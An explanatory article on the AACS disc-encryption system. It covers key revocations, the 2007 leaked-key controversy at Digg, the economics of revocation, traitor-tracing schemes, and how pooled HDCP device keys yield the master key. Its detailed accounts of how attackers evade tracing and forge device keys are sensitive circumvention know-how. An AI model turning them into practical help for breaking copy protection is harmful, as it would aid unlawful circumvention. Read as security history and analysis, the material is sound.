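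The starting dates are also less certain. *Body of Lies*, one of the first films with version 12, had only just opened in cinemas in October 2008, so that is probably the date of the media key block rather than of a disc's release. Version 9 followed version 8 by about eight days. If AACS LA gave manufacturers their full notice, that was too soon to be a response to the August break, and it must have been preparing version 9 already.

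### First-generation AACS since 2009

The document history in AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* (2019) lists two changes from May 2009 that bear on leaked keys. One was bus encryption, which protects data on its way from the disc drive to the rest of the computer. The 2006 version had reserved a place for it but left the details for later. The other was the unified media key block, a second type of media key block for a new class of players. AACS LA says it is better for long-term forensic work, meaning tracing the source of a leak, and can respond to an effectively unlimited number of attacks.

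New discs still had to work in players of the older class, so AACS LA required replicators to put both kinds of key data on each disc. An attacker who found the new players too difficult could keep looking for keys in an old one.

SlySoft closed in February 2016, citing regulatory requirements, but former developers soon continued its AnyDVD software under the name RedFox.

AACS LA has kept issuing new media key blocks, but there is little public information on versions 13 to 64. Doom9 members collected version 65 in June 2018 and version 78 in August 2022, and their list now runs to version 82. Not every new version revokes another program or drive. Version 71 had the same lists of revoked programs and drives as version 70, and version 75 had the same lists as version 72. There is no comparable public list of when attackers broke each version, so it is unclear whether the later revocations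 held for longer than those of 2007 and 2008.

Renewing keys has become routine for people who play Blu-ray discs on a PC. Corel's help page for WinDVD users, *I get the message that "The AACS Key will expire soon"*, says that the program's key needs regular updating. A support page that Sony revised in 2024 covers the error message that appears when an owner has missed an update. The film will not play until the owner goes online, installs any outstanding WinDVD updates and obtains a new key.

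As of 2026, AACS LA can still stop a known set of device keys from decrypting future releases on ordinary Blu-ray. The processing key that arnezami posted still decrypts discs released before 22 May 2007, given their volume identifiers.

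## Why did the attempt to suppress the 2007 key spread it?

After arnezami posted the first processing key in February 2007, it stayed on a few websites for about two months. AACS LA then began telling websites to take it down. By early May, Google searches returned hundreds of thousands of pages containing the key.

### The letters and the law behind them

On 17 April Proskauer Rose, a law firm acting for AACS LA, wrote to Google about pages on Blogger, Google's blogging service. A post on a Harvard blog, *AACS starts sending take down notices over Processing Key* (2007), reproduces the letter. The firm demanded that Google remove the pages and any direct links to the number, post nothing similar in future, and confirm within a week that it had complied. The letter concerns pages that Google hosted and does not mention its search index, although TechSpot's *AACS LA tells Google to stop indexing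 hack or else* treats it as an order to drop the number from search results. Other websites received similar letters.

AACS LA's lawyers relied on the DMCA's ban on supplying circumvention tools rather than claiming copyright in the number. The ban covers any "component, or part thereof" made mainly to break a technical lock on copyrighted works. On this reading, the number was a component of a decryption program, and the blogger who posted it and the company that hosted the blog were supplying it to the public.

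The attempt to suppress the key had a legal precedent. In 2000 a federal court ruled that the hacker magazine *2600* had broken the law by posting DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs, and an appeals court agreed. But DeCSS was a working program, whereas someone who had only the AACS number still needed decryption software and a disc's volume identifier. In Search Engine Land's *Digg Gives In To User Revolt*, the journalist Danny Sullivan doubted that a number could count as a technology, service, device or component, though he was not writing as a lawyer. TechnoLlama's *AACS vows to fight bloggers over number*, by contrast, calls the key a very important element of a circumvention device.

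Under the DMCA, a website that hosts other people's posts can normally avoid liability for its users' copyright infringement by removing material when the copyright owner complains. The Electronic Frontier Foundation pointed out in a legal primer that this protection might not apply, because several courts had suggested that supplying circumvention tools is a separate offence from copyright infringement. AACS LA's letters did not follow the form that the DMCA sets for ordinary copyright complaints, which suggests that its lawyers took the same view. A host could therefore delete everything it was asked to and still face a claim for damages of $200 to $2,500 for each "offer" of a tool.

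### The revolt at Digg

One of the people AACS LA threatened was Cory Doctorow, a writer for the widely read blog Boing Boing. A student in a class he was teaching at the University of Southern California had posted the key on the class blog. Doctorow took the key down, but he wrote about the threat and then linked to a page that urged readers to spread the number.

That page became popular on Digg, a news site where users submitted links and voted them onto the front page. Digg had received a letter from AACS LA and, on its lawyers' advice, began deleting such links. A user called CJ Millisock copied the deleted page and submitted it again. His link collected 15,492 votes, apparently a record, before Digg deleted it too and closed his account. Millisock published an account of this with screenshots.

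On the afternoon of 1 May, Digg's chief executive, Jay Adelson, told users that the site had to obey the law to survive. They responded by submitting links to the key faster than the staff could delete them. For a time, every item on the front page concerned the key. One reader of Felten's blog thought that many users were less angry about the deletion of the key itself than about the deletion of posts that merely discussed what Digg was removing. Some users also pointed out that the trade group promoting HD DVD had advertised on a podcast connected with Digg.

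Kevin Rose, Digg's founder, was flying to Los Angeles while this happened and learned of it from Adelson when he landed. At 9 p.m. Pacific time he announced that Digg would stop deleting the number, writing, "If we lose, then what the hell, at least we died trying." He put the number in the title of the announcement.

Some observers thought this was brave. The Berkman Center's *Digg's Battle Over DMCA* quotes the director of the Center for Citizen Media, who said he deeply admired what Rose was doing. Glaser (2007) predicted in *Digg Users Show Strength in Numbers in DVD Dust-Up* that Digg would "end up in the right" in the long run. Adelson said Digg was disregarding its lawyers because standing by its users mattered more.

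In Princeton CITP's *Digg Users Revolt Over AACS Key*, Felten argued that profit and market share probably explained Digg's reversal better than principle, since its new values happened to match what its users wanted. He also thought Digg could not have held out, because its only alternatives to allowing the links were to close the site or let posts of the key clog it. Rose said much the same later that year in Lindberg's *Kevin Rose*, explaining that Digg had no technology that could stop a mass of users from filling the front page, "other than shutting down the site".

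Digg had already lost control, so the reversal itself is weak evidence of courage. Rose's decision to publish the number under his own name is better evidence, since he did not have to do that and it invited a lawsuit. If a court had treated each post as a separate offer by Digg, 400 posts could have cost the company up to $1 million. But Digg depended on its users' contributions, so it also had a commercial reason to side with them publicly, and Rose's announcement fits either motive.

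### How far the number spread

On the morning of 2 May, a Google search for the number returned nearly 300,000 results. By 4 May, the BBC was reporting almost 700,000 pages.

These figures are weak evidence of how many people had posted the key. Writers Write's *HD-DVD Processing Code Spreads Despite Attempts to Stop It* (2007) gives two counts for 2 May, 32,000 and later 57,200. Metzger's *The HD-DVD key fiasco* (2007), a message to a cryptography mailing list, reports about 50,000 that afternoon, several hours after someone else had found six times as many. Google's totals are estimates, and they vary with how the searcher types the number. They also count pages rather than people, so one busy discussion can add hundreds. Copies in pictures and songs are missed. That Friday, Boing Boing's *AACS vows to fight people who publish the key* (2007) reported more than 802,000 websites, but they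 can't all have been separate sites. Still, even the lowest count is far higher than the few sites that had carried the key until April.

Much of the copying was playful. Keith Burgon, a musician, sang the digits to an improvised guitar tune in a video that drew more than 45,000 plays within about two days, according to The Tech's *In Web Uproar, DVD Antipiracy Code Spreads Wildly* (2007), a reprint of a New York Times report. James Bertelson, an engineer, made a web page containing only the number in disguised form, and nearly 5,000 Digg users voted for it. Others put the number on T-shirts, in a quiz and in a domain name.

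On 1 May the writer John Marcotte designed a "Free Speech Flag" of five coloured stripes. Computers describe a colour with three bytes, so the stripes encoded fifteen of the key's sixteen bytes, and Marcotte printed the last one in a corner. The programmer David Woodhouse put the number into the Linux kernel as part of a check for memory errors. It stayed there for more than seventeen years, until a routine clean-up removed it in 2024.

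### Can anybody own a number?

People spread the key for various reasons. Burgon said he found the attempt to suppress it funny. Bertelson described the protest as a defence of free speech against an industry with expensive lawyers. Many disliked copy protection itself because it limited which devices could play the films they had paid for, and excluded any computer that ran only open-source software.

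Felten tried to explain the mood to outsiders in Princeton CITP's *Why the 09ers Are So Upset*, whose title refers to the number's first digits. He wrote that internet users often respond to censorship by copying the threatened material, but here that material was also an integer. To people trained in mathematics or computing, it seemed deeply wrong that a private group could pick numbers at random and claim to own them. To illustrate this, Felten printed a different thirty-digit number and remarked that, for all he knew, AACS LA might think it owned that one too.

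Several of his readers were unconvinced. They pointed out that AACS LA had not claimed to own the number, only that publishing it broke the DMCA. They also argued that a digital film is a very long number, so anyone who accepts copyright in films already accepts limits on copying some numbers. They added that few people would let a stranger publish their bank details just because they are digits.

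One reader argued that the offence lies in telling people which number is the key. A 128-bit number can have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values. If AACS LA had a million secret keys, somebody choosing a number at random would have less than one chance in 10³² of picking one, so nobody would break the law by accident.

These replies refute the ownership argument as Felten put it. Digg may have encouraged the misunderstanding, because Adelson had told users that the complaint came from "the owners of this intellectual property".

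Doctorow's objection is harder to answer. He said his students had to see how little information it took to undo AACS to understand how fragile it was. Michael Ayers, the chairman of AACS LA, told the BBC that people could discuss the subject freely, "but a line is crossed" when they distribute keys and circumvention tools. AACS LA said in a statement on 7 May that it had asked websites to remove only such tools, including encryption keys, and no discussion or commentary. Ayers seems right about discussion, since a teacher can say the key is sixteen bytes long without printing it. But a website facing damages for each post has little reason to sort commentary from keys carefully, and Digg's staff deleted both, if Felten's reader was right.

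Felten's other arguments do not depend on ownership. He thought publishing the number had almost no effect on copyright infringement, because anyone who wanted a free film could get one more easily elsewhere. People who already despised the DMCA's anti-circumvention rules could therefore break them in a case where the law looked absurd, the harm was slight and thousands of others were doing the same.

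### Could AACS LA have sued?

Lawyers disagreed about Digg's liability. In *Has Digg Dug a Legal Hole for Itself?* (2007), the intellectual property attorney Ian Ballon called the law clear, citing the DeCSS case, and said that being available in many places did not make the number legal. Ben Riley, another attorney, thought it mattered that Digg had repeatedly tried to remove the posts and been overwhelmed. He also questioned whether the number alone was enough for a violation, since the user needed other software and some skill. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, suggested that Digg might have protection under Section 230, a US law that shields websites from liability for much of what their users post, but he considered it risky to leave the key up.

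There was more agreement about whether lawsuits were practical. "It's sort of a violation without a satisfying remedy," the attorney Richard Neff said in *Studios Face Tough Battle Protecting Hi-Def DVDs* (2007), because the studios couldn't realistically sue every blogger. He advised them to change the key instead of filing 250,000 lawsuits against people with no money. David Kairys, a professor of constitutional law, thought Digg's users had a poor free speech claim but that the industry might still lose more than it gained by pursuing them.

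AACS LA seems never to have sued anyone for posting the number, and there is no known criminal case over it. Rose said later in 2007 that Digg had received no more letters.

### What the letters could protect

The leaked key would not decrypt the new discs due on 22 May, and AACS LA had announced the change before it wrote to Google. Hal Finney therefore thought the legal campaign was out of proportion to the key's importance. In a post that Financial Cryptography reprinted, he guessed that AACS LA mainly wanted to limit the distribution of the processing keys that people would find on the next set of discs.

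Ayers gave his own explanation to the Los Angeles Times writer Jon Healey on 2 May. *AACS Diggs a hole* (Healey, 2007) reports that the group wanted to stop people from copying more titles while it waited for new discs to disable the vulnerable versions of WinDVD and PowerDVD, and to show that it would not stand by while others attacked AACS.

The second reason is close to Finney's guess. The first is odd, because disabling the old programs would not protect discs already on sale. Keeping the number off the web would still have helped protect those discs after 22 May, but not much. As Healey noted, unlocked copies of existing films were already online, and one unlocked copy on a file-sharing network is enough to supply everyone else.

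On 1 May, before Digg gave way, Felten argued on his blog, Freedom to Tinker, that the studios' real aim was to stop people from sharing high-definition films. If they could not suppress those enormous files, he reasoned, they had no hope of suppressing a sixteen-byte key. He guessed that AACS LA had expected a few letters to be enough, then kept sending them because stopping would have looked like admitting defeat.

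If AACS LA hoped to deter the next publication, it failed within a month, when the replacement key appeared on Felten's blog. The person who posted it stayed anonymous, perhaps out of some fear of the law, but posting anonymously was easy and didn't make the key any less useful.

### When suppression backfires

On 1 May 2007, Techdirt's *AACS Discovers The Streisand Effect* attributed the episode to the "Streisand effect", in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. The name comes from the singer Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. ABA Journal's *Demand Letters Worsen Alleged Code Violation* said that, at least on the internet, a lawyer's demand letter was virtually an invitation to insurrection.

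AACS LA's letters went largely unnoticed for almost two weeks, until news of them reached Digg, according to The Tech's reprint, so the attempt to suppress the key was not enough by itself to spread it. The key spread widely because Digg overruled the votes of a large group of users who were used to deciding together what appeared on the page. They could respond in seconds by posting the key, which was short enough to fit in a headline, and each new copy made it less likely that AACS LA would single out any one person.

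Famous cases also give a biased picture of how often suppression fails, because a website that deletes a page rarely makes the news. *AACS group will fight bloggers* (Smalley, 2007) reports that AACS LA said numerous sites had cooperated, and that Ayers told the BBC most people had. Nobody has counted how many of those removals lasted. The result in the DeCSS case was similarly mixed, as the program disappeared from the *2600* site after the court ruling but reappeared in haiku and on T-shirts.

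Threats under the DMCA have worked better against identifiable people and companies with something to lose. Because of that law, the cryptographer Niels Ferguson decided in 2001 not to publish his attack on HDCP. In 2014 AACS LA sued the Chinese maker of DVDFab, a program for copying discs, and won a preliminary injunction. The following year, the court allowed the seizure of several of the company's domain names (CDRinfo, 2015).

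## When is it worth revoking a key, and can its source be traced?

AACS LA risked little by revoking the keys that Doom9 members published in 2007, because anyone could already use them on every disc on sale. The choice is harder when an attacker keeps a player's keys private. AACS LA must also find out which player those keys came from, and the attacker can make that difficult.

### The keys an attacker keeps private

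In a series of posts for Princeton CITP in early 2007, Felten and Halderman considered an attacker who has extracted the device keys of one player. He publishes the title keys of a few films each week but keeps the device keys secret for fear that AACS LA will revoke them. AACS LA then learns from an informer which player he is using.

If AACS LA revokes the player, the device keys stop working on new discs and the attacker no longer has a reason to hide them. He can publish them, and anyone can then decrypt every disc released before the revocation, including films whose title keys he never posted. If it does nothing, he keeps leaking some new films, but the rest stay protected.

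AACS LA therefore has to compare the value of the older discs still protected with the value of the new discs that revocation would protect. An attacker who understands this will leak films just slowly enough that revocation isn't worthwhile. One reader of the post added that a revocation would also warn the attackers about the informer. Another expected AACS LA to revoke the key anyway, because a film earns most of its money in the first weeks after release.

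### A race between sales and leaks

Felten then tried to work out how much AACS LA could gain from repeated revocation. In his model for Princeton CITP, the prize is the extra revenue that studios would earn if nobody could break AACS, compared with what they would earn if it had no effect. He made four main assumptions:

- Studios release discs at a constant rate, and the value of protecting each disc decays exponentially with a time constant of L days. After L days, 37% of the value is still to come.
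- A single attacker, who wants only to destroy this value, breaks into a new player every C days on average. The chance of success is the same each day.
- With a working key, the attacker can destroy the remaining value of every disc already released.
- Once he has done so, the authority can revoke that key for all future discs.

Felten found that the attacker should hold back each new key until a certain time has passed since the last revocation, so that enough new discs have come out to be worth attacking. The authority then keeps about C/(C + L) of the value of protection.

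He left out the derivation, but assuming a simpler attacker, who uses every key immediately, gives the same formula. After a disc has been on sale for *a* days, the daily value of protecting it has fallen to e^(−a/L) of its starting level. The chance that the attacker has found no new key since the disc's release is e^(−a/C). Multiplying the two gives the share of the starting daily value the studio can expect to keep on that day. Over the disc's life, this adds up to C/(C + L) of what the studio would have kept with an unbreakable system.

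Felten's authority revokes immediately, whereas AACS LA took at least 100 days to get new discs into shops after each of the first four breaks. If every new disc is open to the attacker during a delay of D days, the authority's share shrinks by a further factor of C/(C + D). The table uses a time constant of 90 days:

| Average days to break into a new player (C) | Share kept with immediate revocation | Share kept with a 100-day delay |
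|---|---|---|
| 21 | 19% | 3% |
| 90 | 50% | 24% |
| 365 | 80% | 63% |

The last column favors AACS LA because it assumes that the attacker starts looking for another key only after the old one stops working. SlySoft apparently had its next key ready in advance.

Felten had no good data for C or L, but he guessed that C would be weeks and L months, which would be bad for AACS. When the first software updates came out in April, he wrote for Princeton CITP that if attackers needed only a few weeks for each new version, AACS LA would be nearly as well off leaving the extracted keys valid. One reader thought L was much shorter, perhaps two or three weeks, because no film on a DVD sales chart had been there for more than five weeks. If C and L are both 21 days, the authority keeps half the value with immediate revocation, but only 9% with a 100-day delay.

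The formula also quantifies the dilemma over private keys. An authority that tolerates a leak keeps the value of the films that the attacker does not leak, while one that revokes the key can expect to keep C/(C + L) of the total value. Revocation is therefore worthwhile only if the attacker would leak more than L/(C + L) of the value. With C at 21 days and L at 90, the attacker could leak up to 81% of the value before AACS LA had reason to revoke the key.

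### Studios, pirates and inconvenience

Several readers objected that neither side behaves like a player in Felten's game. Studios have politics and habits, and many attackers work for fun or reputation. Fear of prosecution can also deter people whose risk of getting caught is small.

Another reader pointed out that the formula gives zero when C is zero, as it effectively was for DVDs once CSS had been broken, yet studios kept using CSS and selling DVDs. The reader's explanation was that most customers find it too inconvenient to search for keys and put together their own software to watch a film. Studios can make this harder by attacking websites that list keys and by keeping easy-to-use programs off the market.

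If that is right, a leaked key destroys only the part of the value that comes from customers willing to go to some trouble. The race between C and L still matters, but less value is at stake. Studios would also have a reason to sue the makers of convenient copying programs even when the keys can't be recalled.

Felten noted that protection might have negative value. He and Halderman could not play their own HD DVDs on their computers because their graphics cards did not meet the AACS rules. If such restrictions drive away more buyers than the encryption gains, a sensible studio would release its discs unencrypted. Felten also agreed that AACS offers little defence against criminals who press exact copies of a disc, since a licensed player will play those copies.

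The manufacturers' interests differ again. One reader observed that a company that makes only players loses nothing when films leak, and may even sell more players if discs are easy to copy. Such a company must pay to protect its keys, while the studios get the benefit.

### Why satellite television is easier to protect

Metzger (2007) argued in *Was a mistake made in the design of AACS?*, a second message to the cryptography mailing list, that the designers of AACS had taken revocation from satellite television, where it worked, and applied it to a business with different needs.

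A satellite company that revokes a receiver has no stock to lose, because its product is a broadcast signal. A studio may have to make new masters and deal with discs already in warehouses. The satellite company can also send its subscribers new smart cards or other hardware, while nobody can count on reaching the owner of a disc player.

The pirates' customers are also worse off with satellite television than with discs, because they need a constant supply of current keys. A new key does not let them receive last month's broadcasts, whereas they can keep a disc until somebody can decrypt it. Metzger concluded that slow leaks do little harm to a broadcaster, but that one new key every couple of months would effectively destroy AACS.

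In Felten's terms, the difference is mostly in L, the time constant with which content loses its value. If L is one day for a live broadcast and attackers need 21 days to break into each new receiver, the broadcaster keeps 95% of the broadcast's value, provided it can revoke quickly.

Metzger probably exaggerated in saying that studios care as much about discs a few months old as about new ones, since the sales charts suggest otherwise. But he was also thinking of aims that the charts do not measure, such as charging different prices in different countries and selling people the same film again in a later format. An old disc keeps its value for those purposes for years.

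### Testing a decoder to find its keys

AACS LA has to identify a player before it can revoke it. Benny Chor, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor introduced the general problem in 1994 as traitor tracing, where a traitor is a user whose keys are used in an unlicensed decoder. The tracing method depends on what the attacker makes available. If he distributes a program or runs a service that decrypts discs, AACS LA can test it.

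Princeton CITP described a website where people upload the key data from a disc and get back the title key. The operator never reveals his device keys, but AACS LA can find them by uploading key data that only half of all players could use. If the website returns the title key, its keys come from that half, and AACS LA splits that half and tests again.

If the website uses the keys of player 3 in the tree of eight players, it can open a media key block made for players 1 to 4 only. It can't open one made for players 1 and 2, so the keys must belong to player 3 or 4. It can open one made for player 3 alone, which identifies the source. Three tests are enough for eight players, and 31 are enough for two billion. AACS LA can run these tests without pressing any discs.

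A decoder with keys from several players is harder to trace. Naor and colleagues' procedure starts with a block that the decoder can open. AACS LA replaces the encrypted media keys in the block with random data, one at a time, and measures how often the decoder still succeeds. The decoder must fail completely once all m entries have been replaced, so at least one replacement must have lowered the success rate by at least 1/m of its original level. The decoder has a key for that entry. AACS LA splits the group of players covered by the entry in two and repeats the procedure until it finds either a single player or a block that every innocent player can open and the decoder cannot. Either result is enough to disable the decoder.

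The procedure assumes that the decoder keeps no record of earlier tests and goes on answering. A simple program may behave like that, but a website's operator can watch the requests. Princeton CITP noted that the operator could limit who is allowed to submit them. Readers suggested that the operator could also refuse key data unlike that on real discs, or use several players' keys unpredictably. In early 2007 AACS LA made it easy to refuse such data, because all discs on sale seemed to use the same processing keys.

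Kiayias and Yung found a more basic limit for decoders that protect themselves when they detect a test. If the number of traitors whose keys are in such a decoder grows faster than the logarithm of the number of users, the authority essentially cannot confirm which of its suspects are traitors.

### Marking the film itself

A careful attacker can avoid these tests by publishing only title keys or decrypted films. Normally every player obtains the same title key and film, so neither helps identify the source. The designers of AACS therefore added sequence keys, a second set of secrets that make players show slightly different versions of a film.

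*Renewable Traitor Tracing* (Jin and Lotspiech, 2007) describes the system with an example in which the studio chooses 15 short scenes in a film and prepares 16 variants of each, with different hidden marks and different encryption. A player can decrypt only one variant of each scene. The studio uses 256 of the 16¹⁵ possible combinations, chosen so that any two differ in at least 14 scenes.

If each scene lasts two seconds, 15 extra variants of each of 15 scenes add 450 seconds of video to the disc, within the roughly 480 seconds the studios would accept.

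Each player holds 255 sequence keys, one for each film in a series of 255. Each key selects one of the 256 versions of its film. Many players share a key for a given film, but no two have the same full set. A suitable code provides enough sets for about 4.3 billion players. Each leaked film then reduces the number of suspects by a factor of 256, so four films can identify a single source.

Attackers can respond by combining scenes from several players. Jin and Lotspiech assume that the attackers can use only the variants they have and cannot create another valid one. When attackers combine scenes, AACS LA needs more leaked films before it can identify anyone. It also gets no evidence from an attacker who stops publishing.

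In February 2007, Felten wrote for Princeton CITP that he had neither seen nor heard of a disc that used sequence keys. He could not explain why AACS LA had made every manufacturer include the feature and then did not use it. His readers suggested that the studios were still learning to produce the discs, and that AACS LA already knew from the Doom9 forum that the keys came from WinDVD and PowerDVD. The version of the specification from AACS LA (2019) still has a chapter on sequence keys.

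### Why tracing gets harder after each revocation

AACS LA has to revoke a player's whole set of sequence keys, because many innocent players share each single key. It does this with a sequence key block, which is arranged in columns. A player tries one of its sequence keys in the first column. If that key has not leaked, the player obtains what it needs for its version of the film. If the key has leaked, the player obtains only a link to the next column, where it tries another key. An innocent player soon reaches a column where its key is still good, while a revoked player goes through all the columns without finding one.

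If r players are revoked and each column has m keys, the chance that an innocent player fails in all c columns is about (1 − (1 − 1/m)^r)^c. Adding columns lowers this risk but weakens the tracing. Attackers with both revoked and unrevoked keys can choose which column to get their version from, so AACS LA must put different versions in different columns to see which key they used. Splitting 256 versions among four columns leaves only 64 per column.

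Jin and Lotspiech worked through an example with 4,096 keys per column, at most 18 columns, and a one-in-a-million chance of locking out an innocent player. Their formula allows about 2,500 revocations if the leaked players are scattered at random. However, AACS gives each manufacturer or model its own block of 64 keys per column. If all the leaks come from one block, the limit is about 32 players, which a flaw in a popular model could quickly exhaust.

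In *Tracing and Revoking Pirate Rebroadcasts* (2009), Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu calculated that in the smaller system, with 256 keys per film, as few as 85 revoked players could between them hold every sequence key of an innocent player. Two players can have the same key for up to three of the 255 films, and 85 times three is 255. They also found that the code can reliably identify members of a group of at most nine traitors. A larger group might produce copies that point to an innocent player.

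Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu proposed using the ordinary device keys to deliver the marked versions, so that players need no sequence keys and revocations have no fixed limit. Jin and Lotspiech had already designed something similar. They had a paper accepted for a conference in 2007 but withdrew it because AACS was about to use the idea commercially. The paper appeared in 2009 as an IBM report.

*Unifying Broadcast Encryption and Traitor Tracing for Content Protection* (Jin and Lotspiech, 2009) describes the unified media key block, which AACS LA added to its specification that year. An ordinary media key block gives every player the same media key, whereas the unified block gives different players different keys, each of which leads to a different version of the film. AACS LA can use the unified block both to test a decoder and to trace a published key or film, and revokes the same device keys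 in either case.

In theory, the new method was much faster. With T traitors, the number of tests needed to trace a decoder grew in proportion to T instead of T³ log T. For 100 traitors, Jin and Lotspiech estimated that the old method took more than 100 million tests of a minute each. They gave the total as 15 years, but 100 million minutes is 190 years. They said the new method would take hours. They also put the old limit on revocations after anonymous leaks at 40, and said the new scheme had no limit.

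### Making one set of keys last

The subset-difference method also lets a patient attacker release a player's keys a few at a time instead of putting them all into one decoder. Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu, in *Pirate Evolution* (2007), named the attack after the successive generations of decoders it produces.

In the eight-player tree, suppose leaf 8 is empty and the attacker has the keys of player 7. The disc has one entry, for players 1 to 7. His first decoder contains only the processing key for that entry, which any of the seven players could have computed. When AACS LA tests the decoder, it learns which entry the decoder uses but not which player the key came from. It splits the entry into one for players 1 to 4 and one for players 5 to 7. The attacker then releases a second decoder with the key for players 5 to 7. AACS LA splits that group too, and he releases a third decoder, which is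 the first to identify the player because its key is for player 7 alone.

The attacker has made three decoders from one set of keys in a tree with three levels. In general, t sets of keys in a system of N players can yield up to t log₂ N decoders, if t is small and the players they came from are in favourable places in the tree. For a full tree of 2³¹ players, that is 31 decoders from one player and 310 from ten. If AACS applies the method only to subtrees of 22 levels, as Finney explained, the figures fall to about 22 and 220. At 100 days for each revocation, 22 decoders would last six years.

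Arnezami's processing key of February 2007 was like the first decoder in such a series. AACS LA could learn from it, at most, which subtree the player belonged to. After WinDVD's device keys were published 13 days later, AACS LA knew exactly which leaf to revoke, so there was no chance of a second or third decoder.

Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu proved that a system can be immune to the attack if every player has its own key and the disc carries a separate encryption for each one. For AACS, that would mean the 34-gigabyte list that does not fit on a disc. A practical defence can only reduce the number of generations of decoders while using a reasonable amount of disc space. For example, dividing a suspect group into 16 parts instead of two would let AACS LA descend four levels of the tree at once. An attacker with one player's keys could then make about six decoders from a 22-level subtree instead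 of 22.

Pehlivanoglu later worked on a defence with the two IBM researchers, Jin and Lotspiech. Their paper *Defending against the pirate evolution attack* (2010) reported that AACS had adopted their solution, which makes revocation less efficient but resists the attack better. The loss of efficiency may be serious. The review *On the effects of pirate evolution on the design of digital content* (2011) compared subset-difference with the simpler whole-subtree scheme after adding such defences to both, and found that subset-difference could be the worse choice in many realistic settings, although its short revocation lists had been the main reason to prefer it.

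### Traitors who publish in the open

Tracing deters people from leaking keys only if they fear discovery. *Traitors Collaborating in Public* (Billet and Phan, 2009) describes an attack called Pirates 2.0, in which many owners each publish a few keys that thousands of other owners also have. Nobody can tell which owner a key came from. The contributors do not have to meet or trust one another.

The attackers publish only keys and labels from near the top of the tree, which apply to large groups of players. Once the published keys cover the top levels, AACS LA can shut out a decoder built from them only by using much smaller groups, each of which needs a separate entry in the disc's media key block. The decoder only has to open media key blocks of a practical size.

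If AACS LA can use up to ρ entries, about ρ log ρ owners acting independently are enough, or about ρ if they can see what others have already published. Each contributor is hidden among at least N/2ρ players.

For AACS, Billet and Phan assumed a media key block of one megabyte with 21 bytes per entry. They wrote that "some thousand" traitors would be enough for the attack and that each would be hidden among a million other users. These figures come from a division error. One megabyte holds about 50,000 entries, so the attack needs about 50,000 contributors if they coordinate, or about 540,000 if they act independently. Each would be hidden among at least 21,500 places in the tree, though among fewer actual players if many of those places are empty.

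One megabyte is also not a strict limit. AACS LA could use a ten-megabyte block, which would force the attackers to find ten times as many contributors, though cheap players might struggle to process a block that large.

The attack looks much less practical with the corrected figures. If all copies of a player program share one leaf of the tree, as people believed in 2007, a million users of WinDVD count as a single contributor. The attackers would need tens of thousands of people to extract keys from separate hardware players in the right parts of the tree. In 2007 and 2008, attackers who could break one software player at a time did not need so many people.

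## Why can forty HDCP devices reveal the master key?

Anyone who has the private keys of about forty suitable HDCP 1.x devices can calculate the master key, and with it the private keys of every other device, because the licensing body makes all HDCP keys from the master key by addition. AACS LA, by contrast, can revoke any number of players, and their owners cannot open a disc that excludes those players even if they pool all their keys.

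### How two devices reach the same number

After two HDCP devices exchange identifiers, each adds up twenty of its forty private numbers, the ones at the positions where the other's identifier has a 1. It keeps only the last 56 bits of the total, so the addition is modulo 2⁵⁶. The result is the key that the two devices share.

*A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, 2001) describes this exchange with vectors and a matrix. The identifier is a public vector v, the device's private keys form a vector u, and the master key is a 40-by-40 matrix S, with u = Sv. Since v contains only zeros and ones, the licensing body computes u by adding the twenty columns of S that v selects.

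When device A connects to device B, A adds up the entries of u_A that v_B selects, and B adds up the entries of u_B that v_A selects. Each total is the sum of the 400 entries of S where twenty columns cross twenty rows. A uses its own identifier for the columns and B's for the rows, and B does the opposite. The two totals are equal if S is symmetric, meaning that the entry in row i and column j equals the one in row j and column i.

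A system with two private numbers per device, arithmetic modulo 16 and this master key is small enough to work through by hand:

```
S =   3  5
      5  2
```

| Device | Public vector v | Private vector u = Sv |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (3, 5) |
| B | (0, 1) | (5, 2) |
| C | (1, 1) | (8, 7) |

When A and B connect, B's public vector selects A's second number, which is 5, and A's public vector selects B's first number, also 5.

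The private keys of A and B are the two columns of S, so anyone who has both sets has the whole master key. They can make private keys for device C without the licensing body's help by adding the columns to get (3 + 5, 5 + 2) = (8, 7). If C connects to A, C uses its first number, 8, and A adds both of its numbers to get 3 + 5 = 8. If C connects to B, C uses its second number, 7, and B gets 5 + 2 = 7. The values match in both cases, so neither A nor B can detect that C has no licence.

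Suppose the licensing body now revokes A and B. C still works because its public vector is not on the revocation list. The revoked keys are still just as useful for making more devices.

### An older scheme with a known limit

HDCP's key exchange closely resembles a scheme that Rolf Blom of Ericsson Radio Systems devised in the early 1980s. *An Optimal Class of Symmetric Key Generation Systems* (Blom, 1985) describes how every pair of users in a network can share a secret key without storing a separate key for each partner. A central authority draws a random symmetric matrix and uses it to give each user k secret numbers, from which the user can compute a key for any partner.

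Blom stated that this saving weakens security against users who pool their numbers. Fewer than k such users learn nothing about the keys of other pairs, but k of them learn every key in the network.

HDCP sets k at 40, so a device's private keys take up 280 bytes. Storing a separate 56-bit key for each of a million possible partners would take seven megabytes. But Blom's scheme is safe only if fewer than k users are dishonest or careless, and HDCP devices belong to millions of people.

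HDCP also lacks Blom's guarantee below the limit. Blom chose the public vectors so that no k of them are redundant. In HDCP, one identifier can be a combination of just a few others. Take identifiers of four digits with two ones each:

(1,1,0,0) + (0,0,1,1) − (1,0,1,0) = (0,1,0,1)

Anyone with the private keys of the first three devices can combine them in the same way to get working keys for the fourth. The May 2001 note *Apparent HDCP authentication protocol weaknesses* (Crosby, 2001) estimated that each additional independent device roughly doubles the number of identifiers an attacker can forge. One remedy it listed was to revoke everything that could be calculated from the leaked keys, but this would also shut out some honest customers' devices, and after forty suitable leaks it would shut out all of them.

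### How many devices an attacker needs

In the toy system, each device's private vector is a column of the master key. A real device has the sum of twenty columns, so an attacker has to solve equations to separate them. The matrix has 1,600 entries and each device supplies forty equations, so forty devices supply as many equations as there are entries. Crosby and colleagues reported that a desktop computer could solve the equations in a few seconds.

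Some sets of forty devices are not enough, because some of their equations can be derived from the others. Felten's first example in Princeton CITP's *Making and Breaking HDCP Handshakes* (2006) had this problem. It used four devices with four numbers each, and the devices' identifiers selected numbers 1 and 2, 2 and 4, 1 and 3, and 3 and 4. Adding the first and last equations gives the total of all four numbers, and so does adding the middle two, so the fourth equation adds no information. Readers who tried the algebra found that they couldn't solve it, and Felten changed one of the devices.

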